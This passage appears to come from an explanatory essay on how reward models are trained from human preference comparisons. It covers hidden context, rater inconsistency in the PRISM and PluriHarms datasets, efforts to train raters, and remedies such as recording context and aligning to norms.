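Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. Reading about them gives users an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

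If low-income students gained only 2 units, leaving the grants out would be better on average, since 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, but every comparison would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average utility. The standard method succeeds in some cases, such as when the variation caused by hidden context follows the same bell curve for every answer.

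People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so random errors in their choices give some information about how strong their preferences are. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows why this information is often not enough. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 10. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 51% of comparisons and gets a slightly higher score. On average, though, raters prefer B by 2.3 units. If the second group's preference doubled to 20 units, the data would hardly change, because its members already choose B nearly every time. The standard fit therefore gives too little weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

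Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses only the majority's preferred answer in each pair. They prove that it ranks answers by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial raters modelled on real people, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not solve the problem in the example above, where a minority feels far more strongly than the majority, so utilities are not spread symmetrically.

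Average utility may not be the right target. The standard gamble could not show whether one traveller's 0.6 was worth more than another's, and comparing raters' utilities has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably choose the Borda count, but most developers use it without having chosen it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda count.

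### Detecting disagreement

A model can at least show where raters probably disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When they combined the two sets of comparisons without labelling which was which, the answers explained 0.53 of the variation in scores, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

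They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious model in the last row below lowers the score of any answer with a wide range.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
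| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution roughly halved the failures and reduced helpfulness slightly. But the models with ranges have their own identification problem, because an answer that leads by 1 with a spread of 1 wins as often as one that leads by 2 with a spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by collecting two extra labels for each answer, which record whether it is better than each of two fixed standards.

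Comparisons of two answers also cannot show what kinds of raters there are. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But if raters ranked all three answers, B would always come in the middle in the first population and only a third of the time in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports Qin and colleagues' general result that identifying the mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers.

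### Whether the raters had preferences

All these methods assume that each rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine raters' judgements. They distinguish four kinds of response: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences (some of which may still be unsettled), and measurement artefacts, where the rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task.

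They propose four tests of consistency. A rater should respond similarly when she sees the same item again later, when its wording changes, and when the order changes, and her responses to different items about the same value should be consistent with each other. These tests apply to chatbots the methods that Converse and the researchers on preference reversals used.

Few datasets allow such tests, because the same person seldom rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36%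 in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

These figures overstate the problem, because many of the inconsistent scores were for items that differed, and such scores are no evidence that a rater lacks a preference. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts or the chatbot's answers were not identical, so the rater may just have liked one answer better. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other. In one pair, one request asked how a school records pupils' grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about them. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases where the rater agreed with the researchers about which request was more harmful and scored it more than 15 points higher.

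The stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.

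The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an answer, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and thanks as non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting three times may have thought it was fine each time and used the scale carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% they classified as non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all ratings.

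Three of the PluriHarms pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Raters as a group also scored the first request higher, by 15 points on average, and some may have taken the second for an ordinary engineering question, so this person's scores may reflect more than surface wording. Raters had to judge whether a helpful answer would do harm in the real world, which depends on what they know about reactors as well as on what they value.

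These are scores, whereas most reward models use comparisons. A person who scores a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next may still always prefer it to a rude one.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each person's harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Most people varied less than chance would predict, which is evidence against the strongest version of the existence claim. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different people.

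If the people removed were answering at random, the remaining verdicts should be better. But the measure may also penalise people who distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. For example, a question about which degrees bank executives hold and a request for pupils' personal details might both come under privacy. Someone who scores the first at 0 and the second at 90 varies a lot within the theme, while someone who scores both at 90 seems consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

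Consistency tests cannot detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and another practical, and each can pass every test by applying her own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the instructions, or checking whether particular questions work differently in different groups. The tests also cannot detect a problem of construct validity, such as raters who all reliably prefer answers that are confident but wrong. Detecting that takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether users later find that an answer solved their problem.

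Standard checks on reward models may miss even large faults in the data. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their choices, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable judgements showed no visible change in the usual measures of quality.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

If people's choices do not fit the formula, developers can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach. Their participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost 1 point for each move, earned 1 for each coin and earned 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short routes.

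There are at least two sensible ways to compare two routes. Suppose a car starts six moves from the goal. One route takes it three moves further away and collects two coins, for a total of −1 points. The other takes it three moves closer, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first route. Someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second, because a driver who continues as well as possible will finish with 44 points after the second route and 40 after the first. Researchers call the loss from poor decisions "regret". If they train a reward model on the assumption that people use one method when people actually use the other, the model's values for the coins and the goal will be wrong.

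The researchers tried to move people towards each method in several ways and compared them with people who had no such guidance.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards adding points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant total for each route | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| The same training, then a different game | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
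| Changing the question | 9 | Small effect | No clear effect |

The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, one new question moved people significantly towards a method the researchers had not intended. Models fitted to the guided choices usually recovered the game's points better, but training people to add up points made the results worse. The groups were small, and the tasks were very different from judging a chatbot's answers.

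Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is a fair description in the game, where the rules fix what a coin is worth. The researchers could check whether guided choices led to more accurate estimates of these known values, and if they did, the measurement had improved.

The game sets the points, though, and a participant might enjoy collecting coins for its own sake. A chatbot's answer has no official value to check a rater's choice against. If developers train raters to prefer short answers, the raters' choices will become more consistent and the model will predict them better, but the raters may just have learned the developers' taste. Rewording the question is ambiguous in the same way, because a person can prefer one path and still think that the other reflects better decisions. One test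 would be to let trained raters use the chatbot for their own purposes some weeks later. If they chose the kind of answers they had favoured after training, it would be more likely that the training had helped them express what they wanted, although it could also have changed their tastes.

### Remedies and their costs

Recording context is the most direct remedy. If a developer records whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, they can fit two models and decide openly how to balance them. But the developer has to guess in advance which facts will matter, and some of those facts, such as a student's family income, are private.

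Repeating questions is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, a developer pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They estimate that also testing different wordings would bring the extra cost to 15–25%, and that a full study with interviews would add at least 50%. Repeating 5% of the ratings gives only a rough idea of any one person's reliability. If someone answers 16 of 20 repeated questions the same way, their true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

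Modelling raters separately would keep the two groups in the 90% and 10% example apart. It requires many comparisons from each person, or rankings of several answers, and is worth doing only if people's preferences are stable enough to model. The developer must then decide how to handle the differences. A chatbot can adapt to each user's taste for long or short answers, but it needs a common policy on dangerous requests. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect disagreement can still select one answer where several were acceptable.

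Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. This would show whether they take "helpful" to mean comforting or practical, and a rater who has to explain a score of 0 for the reactor request might notice her mistake. But it takes longer, and reflection can change a preference as well as clarify it. People who don't notice that someone has swapped their choice may also give reasons that had little to do with what they chose.

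In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) make the more radical proposal that developers stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that preferences are hard to use as a coherent goal for an AI system because they change over time and depend on context and on other people's preferences. They also argue that raters' comparisons typically don't express the preferences they would have as users. A rater who marks down bomb-making instructions is applying a standard of harmlessness, whether or not she would enjoy reading them. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about the standards, and developers should aim for the norms that a good assistant ought to follow, as a hospital expects a nurse to follow the norms of nursing rather than each patient's wishes.

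This turns part of the content claim into an advantage, because if the data reflect norms instead of tastes, they capture what developers should have wanted to measure. It also gives error a clearer meaning, because a rater who misapplies an agreed rule has made a mistake that others can point out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* accepts the argument, but its objection to static snapshots applies to norms too, since a standard agreed this year may be out of date in ten years.

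Using norms still requires measuring people's judgements about which norms they accept and what those norms require in each case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues which found that raters have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often use it differently. Everyone might agree that an assistant should be honest and kind, but disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel.
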